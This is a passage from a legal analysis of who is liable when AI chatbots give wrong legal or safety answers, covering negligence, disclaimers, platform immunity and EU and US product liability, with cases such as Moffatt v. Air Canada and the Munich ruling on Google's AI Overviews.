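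Utah's working group has proposed an exception that would require less of providers. Under its August 2026 draft, an AI tool could provide legal services if it displayed three conspicuous notices: that it is not a lawyer, that users' conversations with it are not confidential and could be used in a lawsuit, and that it makes mistakes and can't replace a lawyer's advice. An earlier version, in the April papers for the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026), would have let such tools draft documents but not give advice on a person's own case. The August draft drops that restriction, but the group had not decided whether to require a lawyer's involvement, and the proposal still had to go to public comment.

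The group's main model is the Texas exemption for software that carries a disclaimer. The draft calls it recent, but it dates from 1999. Lucian Pera, a Tennessee lawyer who advised the group, also favours the Texas approach because uncertainty about the law discourages companies from building useful tools.

Utah's proposal would remove most of that uncertainty, but it would drop the sandbox's main safeguards. Nobody would check a tool before launch, and the provider would not have to report anything afterwards. Users could still sue over bad advice, but according to the draft itself, people who can't afford a lawyer probably couldn't afford a lawsuit. Users would therefore depend largely on the notices for protection, and the experiments by Schneiders and colleagues give little reason to think that labels make people cautious.

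### Tax returns and medical software

In most American states, anyone can prepare tax returns for pay after registering with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. The IRS tried to require an exam and yearly training, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency lacked the power. The IRS therefore enforces its standards mainly after a return has been prepared. Preparers must sign their work, and the IRS can fine them for unreasonable positions or ask a court to ban them. The undercover visits that McTigue described suggest that this enforcement does not ensure accuracy. Makers of tax software must also run the agency's test returns through their programs before they can file electronically. Similar rules for a legal chatbot would require a registered operator, its name on every document, and official test cases that change with the law. Such tests would be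 harder to write for law than for tax, because a tax return usually has one correct total, while a dispute with a landlord may have several defensible answers.

Software that diagnoses or treats disease can count as a medical device, and regulators ask for more evidence as the possible harm increases. In the United States, a manufacturer has to state the software's intended use and, for riskier products, show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale that it is reasonably safe and effective. The FDA can approve a plan for changes, so that the manufacturer does not have to apply again for each update. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and the FDA can order a recall. The law exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions, provided that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but this exemption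 does not cover software for patients. Similar rules for legal chatbots would require tests for each stated use, a plan for updates, and reports of serious harm, such as when a user misses a deadline and loses their home. But the rules would depend on the use the company states, so it could avoid them by calling its product a general assistant, even if millions of people asked it about evictions.

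### How insurers treat AI errors

Insurance can pay for mistakes that supervision does not prevent, but some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional liability policies, which rules out claims arising from almost any use of AI. A company that offers legal answers could therefore have professional insurance that does not cover its chatbot.

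Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2025, Armilla has offered policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, such a policy might cover the resulting losses. It might not help a user who received one of the 5% of answers that the insurer already expected to be wrong.

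English law firms have less freedom to buy narrow cover. The SRA's minimum terms restrict what an insurer may exclude, and AI errors are not among the permitted exclusions, so a client of Garfield is better protected than a customer of an unregulated chatbot. A firm run as a company must normally have cover of at least £3 million per claim. That is ample for one lost debt of £10,000. But if the same software fault cost 1,000 clients £5,000 each, the total would be £5 million, and the insurer might argue that the losses formed a single claim.

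Insurance also influences which services reach the public. Ransom Wydner, formerly of the legal technology company SixFifty, spoke to Utah's working group in March 2026 about the risks that providers weigh. The discussion suggested that many providers worry less about prosecution by a regulator than about lawsuits, insurance and their reputation. An exemption from the licensing rules would not remove those worries, because a user who lost money could still sue.

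## Negligence, misrepresentation and disclaimers

A user who loses money by following a chatbot's answer can sue the company that provides the chatbot for negligent misrepresentation. The user has to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that the answer was false, and that the company did not take reasonable care over it. They also have to prove that they reasonably relied on the answer, would otherwise have acted differently, and suffered a loss as a result.

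Suppose a chatbot tells the driver from the unmarked crossing that both drivers always share the blame equally, and the driver accepts the insurer's offer to pay half of a €4,000 repair bill. The driver can use § 8 of the StVO to show that the statement was false, but the loss is harder to establish. It is €2,000 if a court would have awarded the full bill, but only €1,000 if the court would have deducted a quarter for speeding and awarded €3,000. The company could also argue that the driver wanted the money quickly and would have settled anyway.

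### Financial loss and physical harm in the United States

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement has one rule for financial loss and another for physical harm.

Section 552 covers financial loss caused by people who, in the course of business or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest, carelessly give false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions". They are liable only to people they meant to guide or knew the recipient would pass the information to, and only for the kind of transaction they had in mind. In *Sain v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (2001), the Iowa Supreme Court explained that courts set such limits because they feared unlimited liability to unknown people. That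 fear applies strongly to a chatbot that can give thousands of people the same wrong deadline.

The requirement of a business transaction could defeat many users' claims. In *Allen v. Steele* (2011), a Colorado Supreme Court case, a man injured in a car accident and his wife asked a lawyer about suing the other driver. According to their complaint, the lawyer told them they had five years to sue. The limit was three years, and they missed it. The court rejected their claim for negligent misrepresentation because advice given in a consultation about a possible lawsuit is not guidance in a business transaction. The driver who accepted half the repair bill could at least argue that a settlement is a transaction, but a tenant who missed a court deadline because of a chatbot's wrong answer could not make that argument in Colorado.

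Iowa allows claims over a wider range of advice. Bruce Sain, a high-school basketball player, alleged that his guidance counsellor told him a course in technical communications would count towards college eligibility. It did not, and Sain lost a five-year scholarship. The Iowa court let his claim proceed. But Iowa imposes this duty only on those in the business or profession of supplying information, not on a company that gives information incidentally while selling something else. OpenAI arguably supplies information as a business, whereas an airline sells flights, so a passenger misled by an airline's chatbot might have to use a different kind of claim in Iowa. The Tennessee Supreme Court does not restrict the duty to professionals, but according to the Iowa court's survey of other states, it rejected a later claim because the advice concerned personal affairs, not business.

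Section 311 covers physical harm and does not require a business transaction. A person who negligently gives false information is liable for physical harm that results when someone acts in reasonable reliance on it. The rule protects the person who received the information and anyone else the speaker should have expected that person's actions to endanger. If a chatbot tells a driver that slower vehicles must always yield, and the driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist could sue under section 311 without having seen the answer.

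### The English rule

The modern English law of negligent misstatement dates from Hedley Byrne v Heller (1963). An advertising agency asked its bank to find out whether a client, Easipower, could pay its bills. Easipower's bank, Heller, replied that the company was good for its ordinary business, but gave the reference "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000.

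The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a duty of care can exist without a contract. It arises when someone with special skill or knowledge takes responsibility for a statement and should know that the other person will rely on it. The agency still lost because Heller's disclaimer showed that the bank had not taken responsibility. A chatbot company would probably make the same argument. Unlike section 552, English law does not require a business transaction, so a tenant with a personal problem starts with a stronger claim in England than in Colorado.

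### What standard a chatbot would have to meet

Lawyers owe their clients the skill and care of a reasonably competent lawyer doing the same kind of work. They can lose a case, or make a judgement that others would not have made, without being negligent. Giving the wrong deadline for filing a lawsuit usually falls below this standard, because a competent lawyer would have looked it up.

A malpractice claim covers financial loss without requiring a business transaction, but in Colorado it requires a lawyer-client relationship. The trial court dismissed the Steeles' malpractice claim partly because they had not alleged such a relationship, and they did not appeal that decision. In Togstad v. Vesely, the Minnesota case that Pierga applied to ChatGPT, a woman won after only an unpaid consultation in which the lawyer told her she had no case. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, is therefore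 too strict when he says in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) that malpractice requires "some kind of a contract".

The client must also prove what would have happened with competent advice. In the United States, a client who missed a deadline generally has to show that they would have won the original lawsuit. English courts can instead compensate the client for the lost chance of winning, so a client with a 60% chance of winning £10,000 might receive £6,000.

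A court could apply the same standard to a chatbot and ask whether a competent lawyer would have given the answer. That standard would suit a law firm such as Garfield, whose solicitors are responsible for its output, or a company that advertises its service as equal to a lawyer. The developer of a general chatbot would prefer the standard for publishers. American courts have generally not required publishers to check the facts in the books they sell, so a reader who follows a wrong statement usually has no claim against them. But a chatbot, unlike a book, may apply the law to one user's facts.

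For a general chatbot, the most likely standard is that of a reasonable software company. The court would examine how the company designed, tested and updated the system. One way to judge its precautions comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who proposed in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the harm. For a service with many users, *P* × *L* becomes the total harm that the precaution would prevent. The priority service described earlier caused €990,000 of harm a year. If checking its answers against the official text would cost €50,000 and prevent half of that harm, the company would be careless not to do it.

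A company that took every sensible precaution would not be liable for the remaining errors, even if a lawyer would be liable for the same mistake. In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because he had not shown that the company failed to take reasonable care. She rejected the argument that releasing a model that can make mistakes is negligent in itself.

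### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's own chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for a partial refund the day before the return flight. Air Canada refused because its policy did not cover completed trips. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule.

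Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also found that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another and did not have to check the chatbot's answer against the linked page.

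The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages were C$20 too low because of two addition errors. Moffatt's tickets cost C$1,640.36, not C$1,630.36, and the bereavement price of the outward flight should have been C$464.23, not C$474.23.

Moffatt's claim was easy for several reasons. The airline was selling a ticket to the person it misinformed, so the tribunal readily found a duty of care. Air Canada wrote the refund policy and could easily have checked the chatbot's answers against it. Passengers could reasonably expect the airline to know its own rules, and Moffatt's loss, the difference between two fares, was simple to calculate. The driver's insurer would be in the same position if its assistant misstated what the driver's policy covers. But the company does not write the StVO, and a court would have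 to decide whether the insurer had taken on a duty to explain traffic law.

The case also shows little about how carefully a company must test a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT's release. Rivers inferred carelessness mainly from the contradiction between the chatbot and the linked page. The airline did not supply the contract terms it relied on, so the ruling does not show whether suitable terms would have protected it. The ruling was a small-claims decision. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) note in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that no reported South African case has tested the point, although they think courts there might agree with it.

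A German appeals court in Hamm took a similar view in May 2026, when it ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty clinic whose chatbot had made false statements about its doctors. According to Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, the court treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct. The claimant was a consumer association suing under unfair-competition law, so no patient had to prove a loss. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that the judgment was not final and that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

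### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), went further in a case about other companies' reputations. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports on the judgment, which is dated 28 May. Google's AI Overviews had associated two publishers with scams and subscription traps. Google itself suggested searching for the name of the publishers' online shop with the German word for "scam". One overview for that search began with "yes" and then described the alleged scheme. None of the pages it linked to connected the publishers with the dubious companies it named.

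Under earlier German case law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages generally must act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply, because the overview was Google's own statement. Google's system had evaluated the sources, arranged the material in its own way and added claims that the sources did not contain. Google alone controlled the algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the linked pages. The court also reasoned that people need search results to use the internet but do not need AI summaries.

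Google objected that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it by further research. Press law already makes publishers responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The overview was complete in itself and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Checking may also fail, because the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers in Google's overviews, according to an analysis by the AI company Oumi cited by The Decoder.

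The false statements were about the publishers, who had not relied on them as readers. The publishers asked the court to stop Google from repeating the claims, so they did not have to prove that Google was at fault or that they had relied on the statements or lost money. The court barred most of the statements but awarded no damages. Its reasoning would help a misled reader show that the answer was Google's and that trusting it was reasonable, but the reader would still need a legal basis for compensation. Under § 675(2) of the German Civil Code, people who give advice are liable for the results of following it only if a contract, tort law or another statute makes them so. The main tort provision, § 823(1), protects health and property but not money alone. An injured cyclist could use it, while the driver who settled for too little would normally need a contract with the provider.

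Other German courts may not treat every AI summary as the search company's own statement. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes a Berlin judgment of 1 June on overviews that recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. The court found that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, partly because the text followed the search results and linked each statement to a result. In June, Google told Xpert.Digital that it disagreed with the Munich ruling and planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

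### What disclaimers can do

A disclaimer in a contract can limit a user's claim. Without a contract, a disclaimer can still work by showing that the company took no responsibility for the answer, as in Hedley Byrne, or by making it less reasonable for the user to rely on the answer. In Walters, ChatGPT's warnings were one of the judge's reasons for deciding that a reasonable reader would not have taken its accusation against Walters as fact. The journalist who received the accusation had also found out it was false.

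OpenAI's terms of use tell people not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice. The American version also caps OpenAI's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous year, whichever is greater. Google's terms for its generative AI services tell users not to rely on the services for legal advice, and Anthropic's consumer terms tell users to independently check that an answer is accurate before relying on it.

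OpenAI said that its October 2025 rule against tailored advice without a licensed professional had not changed how the model behaves, although some lawyers took the rule for a ban on all legal answers. Bloomberg Government reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at ZwillGen, saw the policy as an attempt to shift responsibility to users. Oliver Roberts thought OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking its terms. A court might have little sympathy for such a countersuit, since the head of OpenAI's health AI team had just called ChatGPT "a great resource" for understanding legal information.

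In the United States, online terms generally bind users only if they had clear notice of the terms and showed agreement, such as by ticking a box. A link at the bottom of a page may not be enough, and courts can refuse to enforce terms that are grossly unfair. European consumer law restricts what the terms can include. A British business can't exclude liability for death or injury that its negligence causes, and its other terms and notices must be fair to consumers. Germany also bars standard terms that exclude liability for gross negligence.

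English courts have rejected a disclaimer even when the consumer had seen it. In Smith v Bush (1989), a surveyor missed a serious defect in a modest house. The buyer had paid for his report through her mortgage lender, and both the lender and the surveyor had disclaimed responsibility. The House of Lords found the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because buyers of modest houses commonly relied on these reports and could not easily afford a second survey. Many chatbot users cannot afford a second opinion either, but someone who used a free chatbot has a weaker case than a buyer who paid for a report.

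Terms of use do not bind the cyclist, who never agreed to them. A visible warning could still weaken the cyclist's claim against the chatbot company under section 311, which requires the driver's reliance to have been reasonable. If a court decided that the driver should have heeded the warning, the cyclist could lose that claim but would keep any claim against the driver.

### Platform immunity and free speech

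American companies may also defend themselves with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why a forum is generally not liable when a member posts bad legal advice. A chatbot company could argue that its model only recombines other people's texts in response to the user's question, much as a search engine selects passages from websites.

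The main reply is that section 230 does not protect anyone who is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The company's own system composed the sentence that told the driver to settle, and that sentence might not appear on any website. At the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in Gonzalez v. Google, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but the Court decided the case without ruling on section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. The argument for immunity is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page accurately, and weak when the chatbot invents a rule or applies the law to a user's facts.

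Companies can argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech, or that it protects users' right to receive them. They can also argue, with some reason, that a developer that faced a claim for every error might stop answering legal questions altogether, depriving the public of useful information. But people who give careless professional advice are already liable, even though they give it in words. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, although she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech.

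The Munich court also considered free expression, but gave Google's interest less weight because the overview came from an algorithm and did not express a conviction that anyone at Google held. American courts may not accept this distinction, since the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information.

### When the developer and deployer are different companies

Suppose the insurer's assistant uses OpenAI's model and tells the driver that slower vehicles must always yield. Moffatt and the Hamm ruling suggest that the insurer is responsible for what its assistant tells customers. But the insurer could argue that it chose a leading model, tested it and had no reason to expect this error. A driver who sued OpenAI for financial loss would struggle to establish a duty of care. Under section 552, the driver would have to show that OpenAI knew the insurer would pass the model's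 information to a limited group for this kind of transaction. A developer that supplies thousands of businesses may know only that people will use its model for many purposes.

The driver will find it hardest to prove which company's carelessness caused the wrong answer. The model may have learned a false rule in training. The insurer may have supplied an outdated guide to traffic law, or told the model to keep its answers so short that it left out an exception. All three mistakes could produce the same answer. To tell them apart, the driver would need the insurer's hidden instructions, the passages the search returned, the version of the model and its test results. The two companies hold these records. Repeating the question may not help, because a model can answer differently the next time and the developer may have replaced it.

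American courts can order companies to hand over such evidence, but usually only after declining to dismiss the lawsuit. German courts have narrower powers. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Without such help, the driver who lost €1,000 would have to pay an expert to reconstruct the answer, which could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

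## When wrong safety information counts as a defective product

Someone hurt by a chatbot's wrong answer may be unable to prove that the company was careless. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks a chatbot whether she may prop open the fire door on the staircase, and it wrongly replies that she may if the building has smoke alarms. A fire later reaches the stairs and burns a guest. To win a negligence claim against the chatbot company, the guest would have to show what the company should have done differently. In a product liability claim, he might only have to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused his burns.

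Courts developed product liability for physical goods such as cars, tyres and insecticides. They have been reluctant to extend it to ideas, and a false statement about fire doors seems closer to an idea than to a physical good. The main American exception is a group of cases about maps for pilots.

### Flight charts as products

Jeppesen turned government data into diagrams and sold them as charts for pilots landing when they could not see the runway. After several crashes, courts held that the charts were products.

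Aetna v. Jeppesen (1981) concerned the approach chart for an airliner that crashed near Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The chart's numbers were correct, but its top and side views of the approach appeared to have the same scale, even though one covered 15 miles and the other three. The Ninth Circuit agreed with the trial court that this made the chart defective.

In Saloomey v. Jeppesen (1983), another federal appeals court considered a chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at an airport in West Virginia. The court distinguished the chart from an architect's plans, which are part of a service to one client. Jeppesen mass-produced its charts, so it had to bear the cost of accidents that their defects caused.

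In Brocklesby v. United States (1985), a plane had hit a mountain in Alaska after its crew followed a faulty government landing procedure shown on a Jeppesen chart. The Ninth Circuit held Jeppesen liable even though it had copied the procedure accurately. By that logic, a chatbot company could be liable for repeating a mistake from a fire authority's website, if its answers counted as products.

### The mushroom guide and the walking directions

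In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers asked the Ninth Circuit for the same treatment. They had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants after eating what they picked. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

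The court held that only the paper and print, not the ideas, could be a product. It feared that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing ideas. The pickers proposed limiting such liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities. The judges rejected this rule because they saw no workable line between a book on how to exercise and a book on how to live a good life. They also refused to make publishers investigate the accuracy of their books.

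The pickers' best argument compared the encyclopedia to flight charts, which also represent natural features for people doing something dangerous. The court answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass. A compass can be defective because it sends its owner the wrong way into danger, even if the device itself injures no one. The court considered the encyclopedia more like a book about how to use a compass. In passing, the judges suggested that software might be treated like a compass if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed".

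This distinction is not very convincing, because a pilot reading a chart and a mushroom picker reading a description both rely on somebody else's account of the physical world. The charts' specialised readership may have mattered as much as their form. Lowering the Bar's *Judge Dismisses Google-Walking-Directions Case* (2011) describes the charts as very technical material for a limited class of people, unlike directions for the general public.

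A Utah trial court considered those directions in Rosenberg v. Harwood (2011). Google Maps had sent Lauren Rosenberg along a rural highway with heavy traffic and no sidewalk, and a car hit her as she crossed. She sued Google for negligence, and the judge dismissed the claim because Google owed her no duty of care. Because her claim was for negligence, he did not decide whether the directions were a product.

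The judge found that the harm was foreseeable but unlikely unless a pedestrian crossed without looking (ruling quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Utah Trial Court Rejects “Negligent Directions” Claim Against Google*). Rosenberg argued that Google was not a publisher because it had given her one-to-one information. The judge replied that anyone who entered the same two places would get the same route. He also thought that checking every route for danger would be too great a burden on Google. Balasubramani (2011), in *Injured Pedestrian Can’t Sue Google for Providing Faulty Map Information*, suggests that the seller of a paid GPS service might not have received the same protection.

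### Which of these a chatbot's answer resembles

Suppose a driver asks a chatbot who has priority at an unmarked intersection, and it replies that slower vehicles must always yield. One argument for treating this answer like a flight chart is that the driver uses it to decide how to drive and cannot easily see that it is wrong. Another is that the chatbot is software that its company markets to millions of people, much as Jeppesen sold the same chart to many pilots.

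On the other hand, if the driver had read the same false sentence in a driving-school textbook, the publisher would not be liable under Winter. It would be odd if the sentence became a product merely because it appeared on a phone. The Saloomey decision also helps the company in one respect, because a chatbot writes each reply for one user, which is more like an architect's service than a printed chart.

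The answer on its own looks more like the mushroom guide, but a chatbot company is in a weaker position than Putnam because its own system generated the sentence. The Utah judge's reply to Rosenberg also doesn't fit chatbots well, since two people who ask the same question can get different answers. A navigation system that displayed "You have priority" as the car approached the crossing would be much closer to a flight chart, because it would be assessing the road for the driver instead of explaining a rule.

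### The horseradish case

The leading European case also involved a reader who followed printed advice. In December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, but the author had meant two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused severe pain. She sued the publisher, KRONE-Verlag.

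The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20* (2021) that a newspaper that printed wrong advice about horseradish was not a defective product under the 1985 product liability directive. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only its medium. Whether a product is defective depends on its own characteristics, such as its presentation and use, and the advice concerned horseradish, not the newspaper. The directive therefore did not make the publisher, printer or author liable without fault, although national courts could still consider negligence or contract claims.

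In *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered*, Mantrov (2023) agrees with the result. He points out that a newspaper could be defective because of toxic ink but not because of false contents. He leaves open whether the same reasoning applies to devices that contain digital content, such as cars with navigation systems. He expects an electronic newspaper to be treated like a printed one under the reform the EU was then discussing.

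### Software is a product, but information is not

That reform became the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which expressly makes software a product, even if users reach it only through the internet and pay nothing. Recital 13, part of the directive's introductory explanation, names AI systems as an example and treats their providers as manufacturers. It also states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", so the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

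A chatbot is software that produces information, so both halves of the recital could apply. The company can argue that the sentence about the fire door is information, that the software ran as it should, and that KRONE decides the case. Under this reading, a chatbot could be defective for overheating a phone but not for giving dangerous advice.

The guest can reply, with good reason, that the chatbot's sentence did not exist until the software generated it, whereas an e-book's contents exist before anyone opens the file. The software's purpose is to produce answers, so their reliability is one of its characteristics, while the horseradish recipe was not a characteristic of the newspaper. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. The directive also treats the traffic data supplied to a navigation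 system as a component of the product, although the data are information.

The exclusion of information appears only in the recital, not in the article that defines a product. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind courts as articles do. The guest's reading seems slightly stronger, but the Court of Justice would have to settle the point. If it agreed with him, a legal-aid charity could face less risk by displaying fixed answers its lawyers wrote, which resemble an e-book, than by letting a model write new ones.

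### Which losses count

Even if the chatbot is a product, the directive covers only individuals, not companies, and only some of their losses. The guesthouse fire illustrates these limits.

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The guest's burns, and wages he loses because of them | Yes |
| Trauma that a doctor has certified as damage to his health | Yes |
| His luggage | Yes |
| Private photos on his laptop, if he cannot restore them free of charge | Yes |
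| The building, if the owner also lives there | Yes |
| Beds that she uses only for the business | No |
| Her booking records | No |
| A fine for propping the door open, if there is no fire | No |

The fine is a pure economic loss, which recital 24 excludes. A tenant who loses a deposit, a worker who misses the deadline to challenge a dismissal and a driver who settles for too little would also get nothing. The directive therefore offers no compensation for wrong answers to most of the legal questions people ask chatbots. It matters mainly for questions about traffic, fire and other safety rules.

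Companies have few ways to limit their liability for covered losses. They cannot exclude it by contract, and under recital 31 a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. The owner's carelessness would not reduce what the chatbot company owes the guest, but it could reduce any compensation the owner claims for herself.

The European Union's rules also help claimants when the developer and deployer are different companies. If a fire-safety firm offered the chatbot under its own name, using another company's language model, the guest could claim the full amount from the firm. He could also claim it from the developer if the model itself was defective, unless the developer proved that the firm's design or instructions had caused the defect.

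### Disclosure and presumed defects

The guest would still have to prove the defect, his injury and that one caused the other. As in a negligence case, the companies hold most of the records he would need. But once he has made a plausible case, a court can order them to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. They may have to compile new documents from their data and present them in a form he can understand.

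The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A false but fluent answer would probably not count as an obvious malfunction, because it looks like a normal answer.

Another presumption is more useful for AI. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as an example, and says the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The guest would also still face ordinary factual disputes, such as whether the owner read the answer before she propped the door open or had already been doing so for years.

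A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would be hard to use for the general problem of models inventing rules, which researchers have documented for years. It might work for an unusual failure that no known test would have revealed.

### How far member states have got

The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made this date one day earlier than in the original text. The 1985 directive still applies to older products. A chatbot already on the market would stay under the old rules until its company substantially modified it, and a routine update might not be enough. In Mantrov's view, the old rules did not cover software.

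Member states had to write the new rules into national law by the same date. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Reed Smith, shows their progress less than four months before the deadline.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
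| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament was due to vote on a new product liability law on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, and the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had passed it that week. The German rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas (2026) in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but five days before the deadline the government had still not sent a bill to parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

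Delay matters because people generally can't rely on a directive itself against a private company. If the guesthouse were in Austria and the new law came late, the guest would have to sue under the existing national rules. Judges must interpret those rules in line with the directive as far as the wording allows, but the wording may not allow them to treat software as a product.

National laws will also differ in ways that affect chatbots. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier to show that proof is too difficult, and that Finland will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. According to an overview that the law firm Covington (2025) updated in August 2026, Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order companies to create new documents, while Finland's limits courts to ordering existing evidence.

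None of this fills the gap for financial losses. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the case for new rules to replace the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew. Lawmakers were still divided over the idea in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Blaming the design instead of the sentence

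American claimants can try to avoid the mushroom case by arguing that the defect is in the system rather than its words. Eran Kahana, who expects Nippon Life's lawsuit to produce a safe harbour for legal AI, makes this argument in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026). Under American law, a product generally has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Kahana thinks OpenAI could have foreseen that people with lawsuits would use ChatGPT as their lawyer, and should have built it to refuse to draw conclusions about a particular person's case. He also proposes that the system state which facts about the court and jurisdiction it lacks, and that outsiders vet it before release.

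Kahana distinguishes liability for what a chatbot said from liability for what its designer allowed it to say. Liability for what it said would require a separate inquiry into every conversation. Liability for the design concerns controls that apply to all users, so one ruling could set a standard for the next system. He thinks a line in the terms of use would not fix a defective design.

He claims that the alternative design already existed in 2012, which is doubtful. A program from that time could refuse questions containing certain words, but it could not reliably recognise a tailored legal conclusion in a free-flowing conversation. His theory is also hard to apply in the Nippon Life case, because the insurer wants its legal costs back and Illinois has generally not allowed product liability claims for purely financial loss since Moorman v. National Tank (1982). It would suit the burned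 guest better, because a burn is a physical injury.

In May 2025, the judge in Garcia v. Character Technologies let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed. Kahana's statement that no court had yet applied product liability to generative AI "in this context" can therefore be true only of legal answers. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed this distinction.

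Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* cites two March 2026 verdicts against Meta as further support. A New Mexico jury found that the company had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms, which led to $375 million in penalties. A California jury awarded $6 million after finding that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their platforms. The post calls the legal setup identical to Nippon Life's, but neither verdict imposed liability without fault. The facts are also only loosely comparable. Endless scrolling can keep a child online whatever the posts contain, whereas a chatbot's failure to refuse a question does harm only when the answer is bad, and a court has to examine the answer's content to determine that.

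### Whether every wrong sentence becomes a defect

The main objection is that a claimant can describe any error as a missing check. If the chatbot is wrong about fire doors, for example, the claimant can say it lacked a fire-door check. If courts accepted such claims, the company would have to guarantee the truth of every answer, which the Winter court refused to require of publishers.

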